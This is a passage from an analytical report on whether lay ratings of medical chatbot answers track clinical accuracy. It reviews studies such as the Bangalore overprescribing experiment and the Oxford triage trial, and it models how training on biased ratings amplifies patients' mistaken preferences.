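Lay readers notice some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, participants trusted inaccurate replies about two points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale. About 75% agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, while about 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was accurate. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference.

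This is the best evidence that ratings can track accuracy, but the survey made the task easier than it would be for a patient. The researchers had told a model to produce some inaccurate advice, so the errors may have been more obvious than a chatbot's unintended ones. The researchers also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Participants saw three replies to each complaint, and the second was always the wrong one, so they could compare it with the first, and an attentive participant could have spotted the pattern. The share who rejected the wrong reply was 42% for the first complaint and over 70% for the last two, which is consistent with learning, although the later errors may have been easier to spot.

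Even under these conditions, 36% of participants accepted the inaccurate reply about a headache with disturbed vision and 27% accepted the one about chest pain, compared with 11% for heartburn. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, since far more people have experience of heartburn than of a bleed in the brain. Five replies are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one held, it would be dangerous because patients would be worst at judging the advice that matters most.

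Less obvious errors barely affect ratings. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The team classed an answer as less accurate when most of the physicians chose "maybe" or "no", as they did for 44% of the AI answers. The team then showed 96 laypeople a mixture of doctors' answers and more and less accurate AI answers, without saying who had written them.

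Participants rated their trust at 4.26 out of 5 on average for the more accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. They considered 95%, 87% and 81% of the answers valid, respectively. Satisfaction and willingness to follow the advice showed the same order. The ratings therefore favoured the more accurate AI answers, but only slightly. Given the variation in individual scores, a more accurate AI answer would receive a higher trust rating than a less accurate one in roughly 56% of random pairings, compared with 50% by chance.

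In one exchange from the study, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know where the air comes from can't tell that this cautious-sounding reply ignores the cause. The doctors' answers also scored lower for ease of understanding, averaging 3.97 compared with about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and unexplained abbreviations.

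The paper's title says that people "over trust" AI, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that a model had written them. Six other physicians who judged the doctors' and the model's answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, but physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers lower. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been better than their label suggests, which would have left laypeople a smaller difference to notice. The study is still a useful warning that clinicians' ratings, the usual standard for judging patients' ratings, are also biased.

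What laypeople notice also depends on what researchers ask them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots answer 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople then scored the 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

| Average score | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
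| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople ranked the three chatbots on whether their answers gave clear steps to take, and the order matched the physicians' ranking for accuracy. Their ranking for ease of understanding was the reverse. Their trustworthiness scores were nearly the same for all three. A thumbs-up combines these impressions in unknown proportions, so it would favour the most accurate chatbot if users give it mainly for clear steps, but the least accurate if they give it mainly for easy reading.

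The scores for individual answers are just as mixed. Of 45 correlations between lay and physician scores, eight were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate (0.47), but found the more accurate ChatGPT answers harder to understand (−0.37). Four of the eight involved logical consistency, and in all four laypeople preferred the answers that physicians found more consistent. This makes sense, because a reader needs no medical training to notice that an answer contradicts itself. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. There were only ten of them, so the exact values could easily change in a larger study.

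Inconsistency in the physicians' scores also limits how strong any correlation could be. The five physicians' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.49, on a scale where 1 means that another panel would give the same results, which implies about 0.16 for a single physician. In Google's trial, only one clinician reviewed each conversation. If those clinicians were no more consistent than the physicians here, even patients who judged quality perfectly would have given ratings that correlated at only about 0.4 with the clinicians' scores. Google's reviewers had detailed definitions for every score and may have been more consistent, but some of the apparent noise in patients' ratings probably comes from the clinicians.

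An older study by Kim and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, found a similar mismatch. It compared AI-drafted and clinician-written replies to patients' messages, and laypeople were more satisfied with the AI drafts. They liked the AI's replies to cardiology questions best, while clinicians scored its replies about endocrinology (hormones and diabetes) highest. The models in that study are long out of date, but readers' habits change more slowly, so the findings may still apply.

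Together, these experiments suggest that lay ratings track accuracy when an error is obvious or makes an answer incoherent, but are almost unrelated to accuracy when detecting the error requires medical knowledge. If developers remove the obvious errors first, ratings will become less informative about correctness as models improve, even if patients' ability to judge answers stays the same.

### When patients prefer the worse treatment

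A firm but mistaken belief about a treatment gives someone a particular reason to prefer the wrong one, which ignorance alone does not. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, looked for this bias in India, where doctors often prescribe treatments that clinical guidelines advise against. One survey they cite found that 61% of outpatients received an injection, although only 5–10% needed one.

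In July 2024, the researchers interviewed 200 people who worked on a large campus in Bangalore, in jobs ranging from driver and kitchen worker to engineer and researcher. They had written three cases with two local physicians, and they presented each case as a pair of WhatsApp conversations between a patient and a chatbot. The two chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but one then recommended what the guidelines advise and the other what many local doctors would prescribe.

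| | Guideline treatment | Overprescribed treatment | Explanation added in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a common cold | Rest, fluids, steam; paracetamol if fever rises | Five days of antibiotics, with rest, fluids and steam | Antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds |
| Toddler with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug | The drug works quickly but is not recommended under age two |
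| Young woman with tension headaches | Painkiller tablets when needed, good sleep and food | Paracetamol injection, good sleep and food | Doctors recommend injections only in acute cases |

In the first phase, 100 participants read both conversations for each case, or listened while a researcher read them aloud in a language of their choice. They then said which chatbot's advice they would accept and why. A participant counted as preferring a chatbot if she chose it in at least two of the three cases.

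Of the 100 participants, 54% preferred the chatbot that overprescribed, a split that could easily arise by chance. But preferences differed sharply by education. Only 28% of the 50 participants who had not gone beyond school preferred the guideline advice, compared with 64% of the 50 with a university degree. Both figures differ significantly from an even split, although the second only just does (p = 0.047). In the overall result, the school-educated group's bias towards overprescribing nearly cancelled out the graduates' tendency to prefer the clinically better advice.

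Pooled together, these ratings would reflect users' education more than the quality of the medical advice. If two thirds of a company's users had not gone beyond school, about 40% of all users would prefer the guideline advice. If two thirds had degrees, about 52% would, and the company would reach the opposite conclusion about the same pair of answers. If it then trained one model on everyone's choices, the larger group's belief about antibiotics would affect the advice both groups received.

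The same kind of cancellation could explain the missing correlations in Google's study. Tan and colleagues did not collect data on education, so they could not check whether some patients' ratings rose with clinical quality while others' fell. They expected the app's users to be more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than the average patient, which would make such a bias less common among them than among the public.

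The reasons people gave in Bangalore help explain the bias. Many expected a consultation to offer something they could not do for themselves. One participant asked why he should take time off work to hear that he needed rest, and another said that "action is better than doing nothing". Some thought that withholding medicine from the toddler with diarrhoea was itself a risk. Others relied on experience, having taken antibiotics for a fever and recovered, though they would almost certainly have recovered without them. Only two of the 100 gave the standard medical reason for refusing antibiotics, that they don't work against viruses.

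These are reasonable ways to judge a doctor if one can't assess the medicine directly. A treatment that has preceded recovery many times looks effective, and a doctor who does nothing may have missed something. But colds get better anyway, so patients can't tell from their own experience whether an antibiotic works better than rest. For the same reason, they would probably judge the advice no better if they rated it a week later.

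Some participants also described the overprescribing chatbot as smarter, more human or more empathetic than the other, although the two had nearly identical conversations up to the final recommendation. The researchers swapped the remaining small differences between them, so the recommended treatment itself must have created most of these impressions. Asking patients only about tone and empathy, and leaving correctness to clinicians, may therefore leave some of the same bias in the ratings, because a patient who got the prescription she wanted may also rate the chatbot as kinder.

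The researchers chose the three cases because guidelines and local practice disagree about them, so the study doesn't show how common such bias is across health questions. It also recorded which advice people said they would accept for an imaginary patient, not what they did when ill themselves. But whether to use antibiotics for colds, injections for headaches or drugs to stop a child's diarrhoea is an everyday decision, and people in many other countries hold mistaken beliefs about at least one of these treatments.

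### What an explanation changed

In the second phase, the researchers showed a new group of 100 people the same overprescribing chatbot. Its competitor gave the same guideline advice as before, but introduced it with the one- or two-sentence explanation in the last column of the table. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. The share who chose the overprescribing chatbot in all three cases fell from 23% to 2%. Participants with less education still chose it more often than graduates did, but both groups chose it less often than their counterparts in the first phase.

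Such a large change from a small addition suggests that much of the bias came from how the chatbot had presented its advice. When it recommended rest without mentioning antibiotics, people could assume that it had overlooked them or had no information about them. The explanation showed that the chatbot had a reason for ruling out the treatment they expected. Several participants said that a stated reason gave them something to check. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, but the groups were similar in age, sex and education, and the difference between 46% and 85% is unlikely to be due to chance.

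However, the experiment doesn't show that explanations make people better judges of medicine. Some participants said that the explanation made the chatbot seem educated, but a false explanation would have the same effect. The overprescribing chatbot never gave an explanation of its own, such as the claim that antibiotics stop a cold from turning into pneumonia. If it had, and most of the participants had switched back to it, the result would mean that people follow whichever chatbot gives a reason. Without this comparison, the 85% shows only that patients will accept correct advice when it comes with a good explanation and the alternative has none. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any treatment, so a chatbot in real use would rarely leave bad advice unexplained.

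A minority disliked the explanation. One person liked the overprescribing chatbot because it was "short and crisp", like the doctors he knew, who had no time to discuss alternatives. Another wondered why a computer would need to justify itself if it was right. A third thought the demands of work made medication necessary, although an antibiotic would not get someone with a cold back to work any sooner.

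### How patients rate human doctors

Patients were rating doctors long before they were rating chatbots, and telemedicine ratings are especially similar to a thumbs-up because patients give them in an app, soon after the consultation. Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined more than 8,000 video consultations for respiratory infections, most of which antibiotics do not help. Patients gave five out of five stars to 91% of the consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86% of those that ended with a different prescription, and 73% of those that ended with no prescription.

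These figures come from ordinary consultations, not an experiment, so some of the difference may reflect which patients received antibiotics. But the order matches what people said in Bangalore. Receiving any prescription accounted for most of the difference in ratings, and the antibiotic added only a few points. Patients may therefore care more about getting a treatment than about getting an antibiotic. If so, a doctor or chatbot could avoid much of the drop in ratings from withholding antibiotics by recommending a specific, safe treatment, such as a named painkiller, with a dose and a date by which the patient should feel better.

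Doctors adjust to these preferences. Raghunath and colleagues cite research in which doctors departed from guidelines more often when they believed the patient expected a drug. Doctors could do this even without a formal reward for high ratings, because disappointing a patient is unpleasant and the patient may go elsewhere.

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and colleagues followed almost 52,000 US adults and found that the most satisfied quarter were 26% more likely to die during the study than the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also had more hospital admissions and spent more on prescription drugs. One explanation is that doctors who try to please their patients give them unnecessary treatment, some of which is harmful. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors often and come to value them. The researchers adjusted for differences in health,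 but a survey can't capture everything that a doctor and patient know about how ill the patient is. The finding is a reason to doubt that satisfaction guarantees good care, but it doesn't establish that satisfying patients increases their risk of death.

By contrast, Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *BMJ Open*, reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience usually went together with safer and more effective care. The association appeared across many diseases, in both hospitals and primary care. This may be partly because well-run hospitals provide better treatment and also leave patients more satisfied. Good experiences can also improve care directly, since a patient who trusts her doctor is more likely to mention an embarrassing symptom or to keep taking a medicine.

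These findings conflict partly because researchers ask different questions. Surveys of patient experience often ask about events patients witnessed, such as whether anyone explained the side effects of a new drug. Patients can answer that accurately without medical training, and the answer bears on their safety. A star rating is an overall judgment, which includes the patient's opinion of the treatment and any false beliefs behind that opinion. The woman with the headache can report whether the chatbot asked how suddenly the pain began, even though she can't judge whether aspirin was the right advice.

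## Whether people make better medical decisions with a chatbot

A correct answer helps patients only if it changes what they do, and neither patients' ratings nor clinicians' scores measure whether it does. To find out, researchers describe a medical problem to people, let some of them use a chatbot, and check what they decide. In the best-known trial of this kind, people who used a chatbot chose the right next step no more often than people who used their usual sources of information, and were worse at working out what might be wrong.

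### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the trial from August to October 2024 and describe it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the cases without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions they would consider. Any condition that at least one of them listed counted as relevant.

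The headache exchange described at the beginning comes from one of these cases, in which a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Like the others, it includes details irrelevant to the diagnosis, so participants had to decide what to mention.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering), or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two cases, giving 600 responses per group. For each case, participants chose a disposition and named every condition they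 considered relevant to their choice.

The team also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, without a participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone: chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

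On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did about as well on dispositions, with no statistically significant difference from any of the chatbot groups. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had listed as a red flag.

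On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". This claim goes further than their trial supports, because participants with and without a chatbot chose the next step equally well, and no group had to rely on its own judgment alone.

Much of the poor result on dispositions comes from the models. Someone who gave GPT-4o the whole case and followed its recommendation would have been wrong about a third of the time, and with Llama 3 about half the time. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests this is because models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience. But the models almost always identified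 the relevant conditions, so the participants' failure to name them needs a different explanation.

### Where the correct answers were lost

In about three in ten conversations, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition. To find out why, the team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those users later mentioned more symptoms. For example, a participant with the gallstones case didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

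The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing information. Two gave a correct answer and then added incorrect ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others wrote mainly about an incidental term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although all participants lived in the United Kingdom.

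More correct answers were lost after the chatbot gave them than before. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appears in 95% of cases when the model works alone, 69% of conversations with users, and less than 35% of users' final answers. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overall decline largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. By this count, however, only about 26 of the 60 percentage points are lost before the chatbot mentions a relevant condition. The two losses aren't fully separate, because when a user leaves out a key symptom, the chatbot may mention the right condition only in passing.

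Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions, about 0.4 per case, compared with roughly 0.5 for GPT-4o's users and 0.6 for the control group.

### Whether users recognised a correct suggestion

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points. Someone who recognised a relevant condition whenever the model mentioned one, and named only that, would have been right in about 69% of cases.

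Users need the same ability when they rate an answer's accuracy. If the woman with the headache can't tell whether migraine or a bleed fits her symptoms better, she also can't tell whether an answer that mentions only migraine deserves a thumbs-up. The participants had an advantage over the chatbot because they could reread the whole case, including details they hadn't typed.

However, participants could also name conditions that the chatbot had never mentioned, so the 38.7% partly reflects what they already knew or guessed. A suggestion could have been reasonable even if none of the four doctors listed it. The question also asked participants to explain their decision, and some may have named only one of the conditions they recognised. Above all, naming a disease is harder than following advice. A person who can't tell a migraine from a brain bleed may still realise that "call an ambulance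 if the pain came on suddenly" applies to her.

Some participants did catch mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another participant held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. But when the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

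### What participants said about the experience

A company usually can't see what a user decided, but it can ask how the conversation went. The Oxford team collected data on both, so the two can be compared.

Participants rated their confidence in each disposition they chose, and were more confident when they were right (p < 0.0001). But with 2,400 responses, a difference of only a sixth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce that p-value, so confidence may be only a weak indicator of accuracy. Participants were also rating their own decisions, which they might doubt even if they liked the chatbot's answer.

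GPT-4o's users were later more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Yet they had been no better at choosing what level of care to seek, and less likely to name a relevant condition. The comparison is imperfect because the control group had not just used a chatbot and presumably answered from past experience or reputation. Still, anyone who looked only at these recommendations would have concluded that GPT-4o had helped.

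The survey did reflect some differences between the models. GPT-4o was the best of the three at choosing dispositions on its own, and the only one whose users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models. Command R+, whose users named the fewest relevant conditions, was the only one whose users were less confident than the control group. People may therefore notice that one chatbot is better than another without noticing that neither has improved their decisions. Users never find out what they would have decided if they had used the NHS website instead, which may be part of the reason nearly all the chatbot users in Yam's survey found the health information helpful.

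Experts can also disagree about the quality of a conversation. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) used the Oxford team's published data. Two raters scored the chatbots' communication skills in 12 of the longest conversations, half of which had ended in a correct choice. When a chatbot failed to reply, one rater attributed it to a technical problem and the other considered it "hostile".

Apple is now collecting users' opinions on a larger scale. WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study* describes an app that answers health questions, lets participants rate the answers, and surveys them periodically. Apple wants to learn whether people trust, understand and benefit from the answers. If Apple relies on what users report, it could repeat the misleading result for GPT-4o, because it would have no control group and no check on what people decided.

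### What a rating of the answer leaves out

If the woman never types that her headache came on suddenly, the reward model doesn't receive the fact that makes the aspirin answer dangerous. A careful clinician who read the conversation might mark the answer down because the chatbot should have asked how the pain began. The woman doesn't know this question matters, so she may well give a thumbs-up, and training would reinforce an answer that fit what she typed but was wrong for her condition.

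Ratings also can't show whether users took in a correct answer. In 100 conversations like those in the Oxford trial, the chatbot would mention a relevant condition in about 69, but at most 35 users would name one at the end. At least 34 users would therefore leave out a correct condition that the chatbot had mentioned. A reward model trained on their ratings would favour similar answers if these users were satisfied, even though they had missed the important point, and would penalise answers containing correct information if they were dissatisfied. Neither result would train the chatbot to state the serious possibility more clearly.

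### Simulated patients

Recruiting hundreds of people to test every version of a chatbot is slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to have a language model play the patient. The Oxford team tried this with GPT-4o. They gave it each case, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per case, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

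Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which cases real people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients' disposition accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on one case than on another, real users' accuracy was only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. Medical exam questions were no better a guide. The team tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of participants had succeeded.

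A company that optimised a chatbot for simulated patients' decisions might therefore produce one that works well with users who report their symptoms fully and interpret advice consistently. The Oxford prompt included instructions for GPT-4o to use everyday language and keep its messages fairly short, but none to forget a symptom or misunderstand a reply. Developers may be able to improve the simulations by using the published conversations to imitate those mistakes, though they would still need real users to check whether the imitation was accurate.

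### Whether current chatbots would do better

All three models in the trial are old, and OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o that was tested. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times, in an article republished by CNA, that current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Those claims rest on the company's own data, but asking more follow-up questions addresses a real weakness. In the same article, Bean asked whether it was really the user's job to know which symptoms to mention, or partly the model's job to ask.

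The trial by Breda and colleagues at Google supports him. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots, all based on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard medical questions or questions they chose themselves. When a participant reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Standard questions worked about as well as questions the model chose.

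This is strong evidence, from people with real symptoms, that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. But the trial measured whether the chatbot identified the illness, not what users did next. A list of five possibilities could make the choice harder, since the Oxford participants chose poorly from an average of about two.

A rough calculation from the Oxford figures suggests that better questions may not be enough. If a new chatbot asked questions good enough for it to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still named one in only half of those conversations, they would succeed in about 47% of cases, roughly the same as the control group did without a chatbot. To do better, the chatbot would also have to communicate its conclusions more effectively. Newer models may do so, for example by suggesting fewer wrong conditions or putting the urgent one first,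 but better exam scores and more follow-up questions don't establish that they do.

An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the trial's comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries for the models alone. This is a fair objection to the 94.9% figure, which is better read as an upper limit than as a level ordinary users should have reached. The objection doesn't affect the more important result, the comparison with the control group.

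Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told The New York Times that people might talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. A real patient can feel where it hurts and doesn't have to pick her symptoms out of a written description, so she might leave out less. But she may also be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly. The Oxford team left out such stress to avoid putting participants at risk. Including it could have made the results better or worse.

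Letting the control group search freely was reasonable, since many people would do that without a chatbot, but it limits how far the result applies. The NHS website gives free, carefully written advice on when to seek care, and most people in Britain know about it. Where people have no comparable source, a chatbot with the same faults might be an improvement. AI-written summaries were also still uncommon in search results during the trial, so a control group today would probably read more text from language models.

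### Other trials

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how people decide whether to seek care before and after reading advice from ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks structured questions about symptoms. In March 2024, they showed each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home, then read advice from one of the two tools and chose again. Missing information was not a problem because the researchers had already entered the symptoms, so participants didn't have to use either tool themselves.

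The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who read Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who read ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after). ChatGPT had received the full description, so omitted symptoms can't explain why its advice didn't help. The advice may have been less accurate than Ada's, less definite, or both, but the comparison doesn't show which.

The result for Ada shows that laypeople can make good use of advice. Ada was right on 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so people who read its advice closed about two thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and Ada's. But the researchers had picked one of the best symptom checkers, and others are much worse. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose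 the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. Language models working alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. A typical model is therefore only modestly more accurate than a layperson, and users can easily lose that advantage if its reply is long or vague.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two systems. Some accepted a recommendation because it matched what they already knew or had experienced. They trusted the system more when its advice seemed personal and when they felt they were talking to someone. Too much information overwhelmed them. A company could raise a chatbot's ratings by making it warmer and more personal, and users would then rely on it more even if its advice had not improved.

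The effect of a conversation can also fade after the user has rated it. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which parents learned about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Immediately afterwards, a GPT-4o chatbot had increased parents' intention to vaccinate about as much as standard written public health materials had. After 45 days, parents who had read the materials were more likely to intend to have their child vaccinated than those who had used the chatbot.

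A much larger trial in China could show whether newer models help. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry for a trial that ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 adults. Each person read one of 48 cases, suggested up to three causes, and chose how soon to seek care. They then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The models included DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

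The rule for excluding hasty participants could make the chatbot appear to help even if it had no effect. The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but set the limit at six minutes for the chatbot group and three minutes for the search group. Someone who took four minutes would stay in the search group but be dropped from the chatbot group. The limits differ for a reason, since chatbots take longer to use. But if hasty participants make worse decisions, the rule could remove more of them from the chatbot group.

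## What optimisation does to a weak or biased rating

In most experiments so far, patients' ratings were only weakly related to clinical quality. This matters in training because the chatbot writes many answers and training favours those with the highest predicted ratings. A simple statistical model, with correlations chosen for illustration rather than measured, shows how this selection affects quality.

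### Picking the answer with the highest rating

Suppose that an answer's clinical quality and lay rating are jointly normal with correlation ρ, both measured in standard deviations from the average answer. An answer with rating r then has an expected quality of ρr. If ρ is 0.1, an answer rated two standard deviations above average has an expected quality only 0.2 standard deviations above average.

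Now suppose the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest R. Han and colleagues did this with four answers at Meta, then trained the model towards the chosen one. The chosen answer's expected rating is mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so

expected gain in quality = ρ × mₙ.

The value of mₙ is about 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With 16 answers, quality rises by 0.18 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.1, stays the same if it is 0, and falls by 0.35 if it is −0.2. An average answer would move to about the 57th percentile in the first case and about the 36th in the last. The rating rises by 1.77 standard deviations in all three cases, so a company that looked only at ratings would think they were equally successful.

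Normal draws are a simplification, but they describe some real experiments well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used the smaller models to select answers, through either best-of-n or an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The gains grew much as they would if someone used noisy comparisons to pick the largest of several normal draws.

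### Mixing ratings with clinical scores

Companies usually combine users' ratings with other signals. Suppose a clinical score C has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and the lay rating has a correlation of −0.2. Assume also that C and R are independent given Q, which makes the correlation between them 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12. A program picks the best of 16 answers by the mixed score

S = wR + (1 − w)C,

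where w is the weight on lay ratings. The gain is 1.77 times the correlation between S and Q, which takes two quantities to work out:

covariance of S and Q = −0.2w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.8w

variance of S = w² + (1 − w)² − 0.24w(1 − w).

At w = 0.25, the covariance is 0.4 and the variance is 0.58. The correlation is 0.4/√0.58, or about 0.53, and the gain is 0.93. The table shows the same calculation for other weights, and for lay ratings with correlations of 0 and 0.1.

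| Weight on lay ratings | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if ratings are biased (−0.2) | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Gain if ratings are noise (0) | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Gain if ratings are weakly informative (0.1) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Noise in the lay ratings dilutes the clinical score, but some gain remains as long as the clinical score has any weight. Biased lay ratings cancel the gain completely when their weight is 0.75, even though clinicians supply the other quarter of the score.

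Weakly informative ratings barely help. At their best weight, about 0.1, they raise the gain only from 1.060 to 1.066. A company may still want lay ratings because they show whether people understand and like the answers, but on these assumptions they would add little clinical quality.

The table also assumes that clinical scores vary as much as ratings do, which may no longer hold as models improve. If the spread of the clinical scores shrinks to a third of the spread of the ratings, a weight of 0.25 has the effect that 0.5 has in the table. With biased ratings, the gain then falls from 0.93 to 0.53 standard deviations of the remaining variation in quality.

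### How training amplifies a slim majority

Reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives each answer. With the usual penalty for drifting, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β lets the reward change the model a great deal. The best possible solution is

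π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

For two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

In the Bangalore interviews, 54% preferred the overprescribing chatbot. That figure doesn't measure a choice between two particular answers, so it is only an illustration here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54 to 46 preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(54/46), or 0.16. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by exp(0.16/0.1), or about 5. Two answers that started equally likely end up at about 83 to 17.

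At β = 1, the model would reproduce the 54 to 46 split. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculates that at β = 0.1 an 80 to 20 preference leads the model to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, even the 54 to 46 split would produce odds of about nine million to one.

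Amplification is useful when the majority is right. If 54% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make random mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 83% of the time is better than one that matches the raters' 54%. Slocum and colleagues compare this effect to a majority vote. The formula also amplifies a false belief if the majority shares it.

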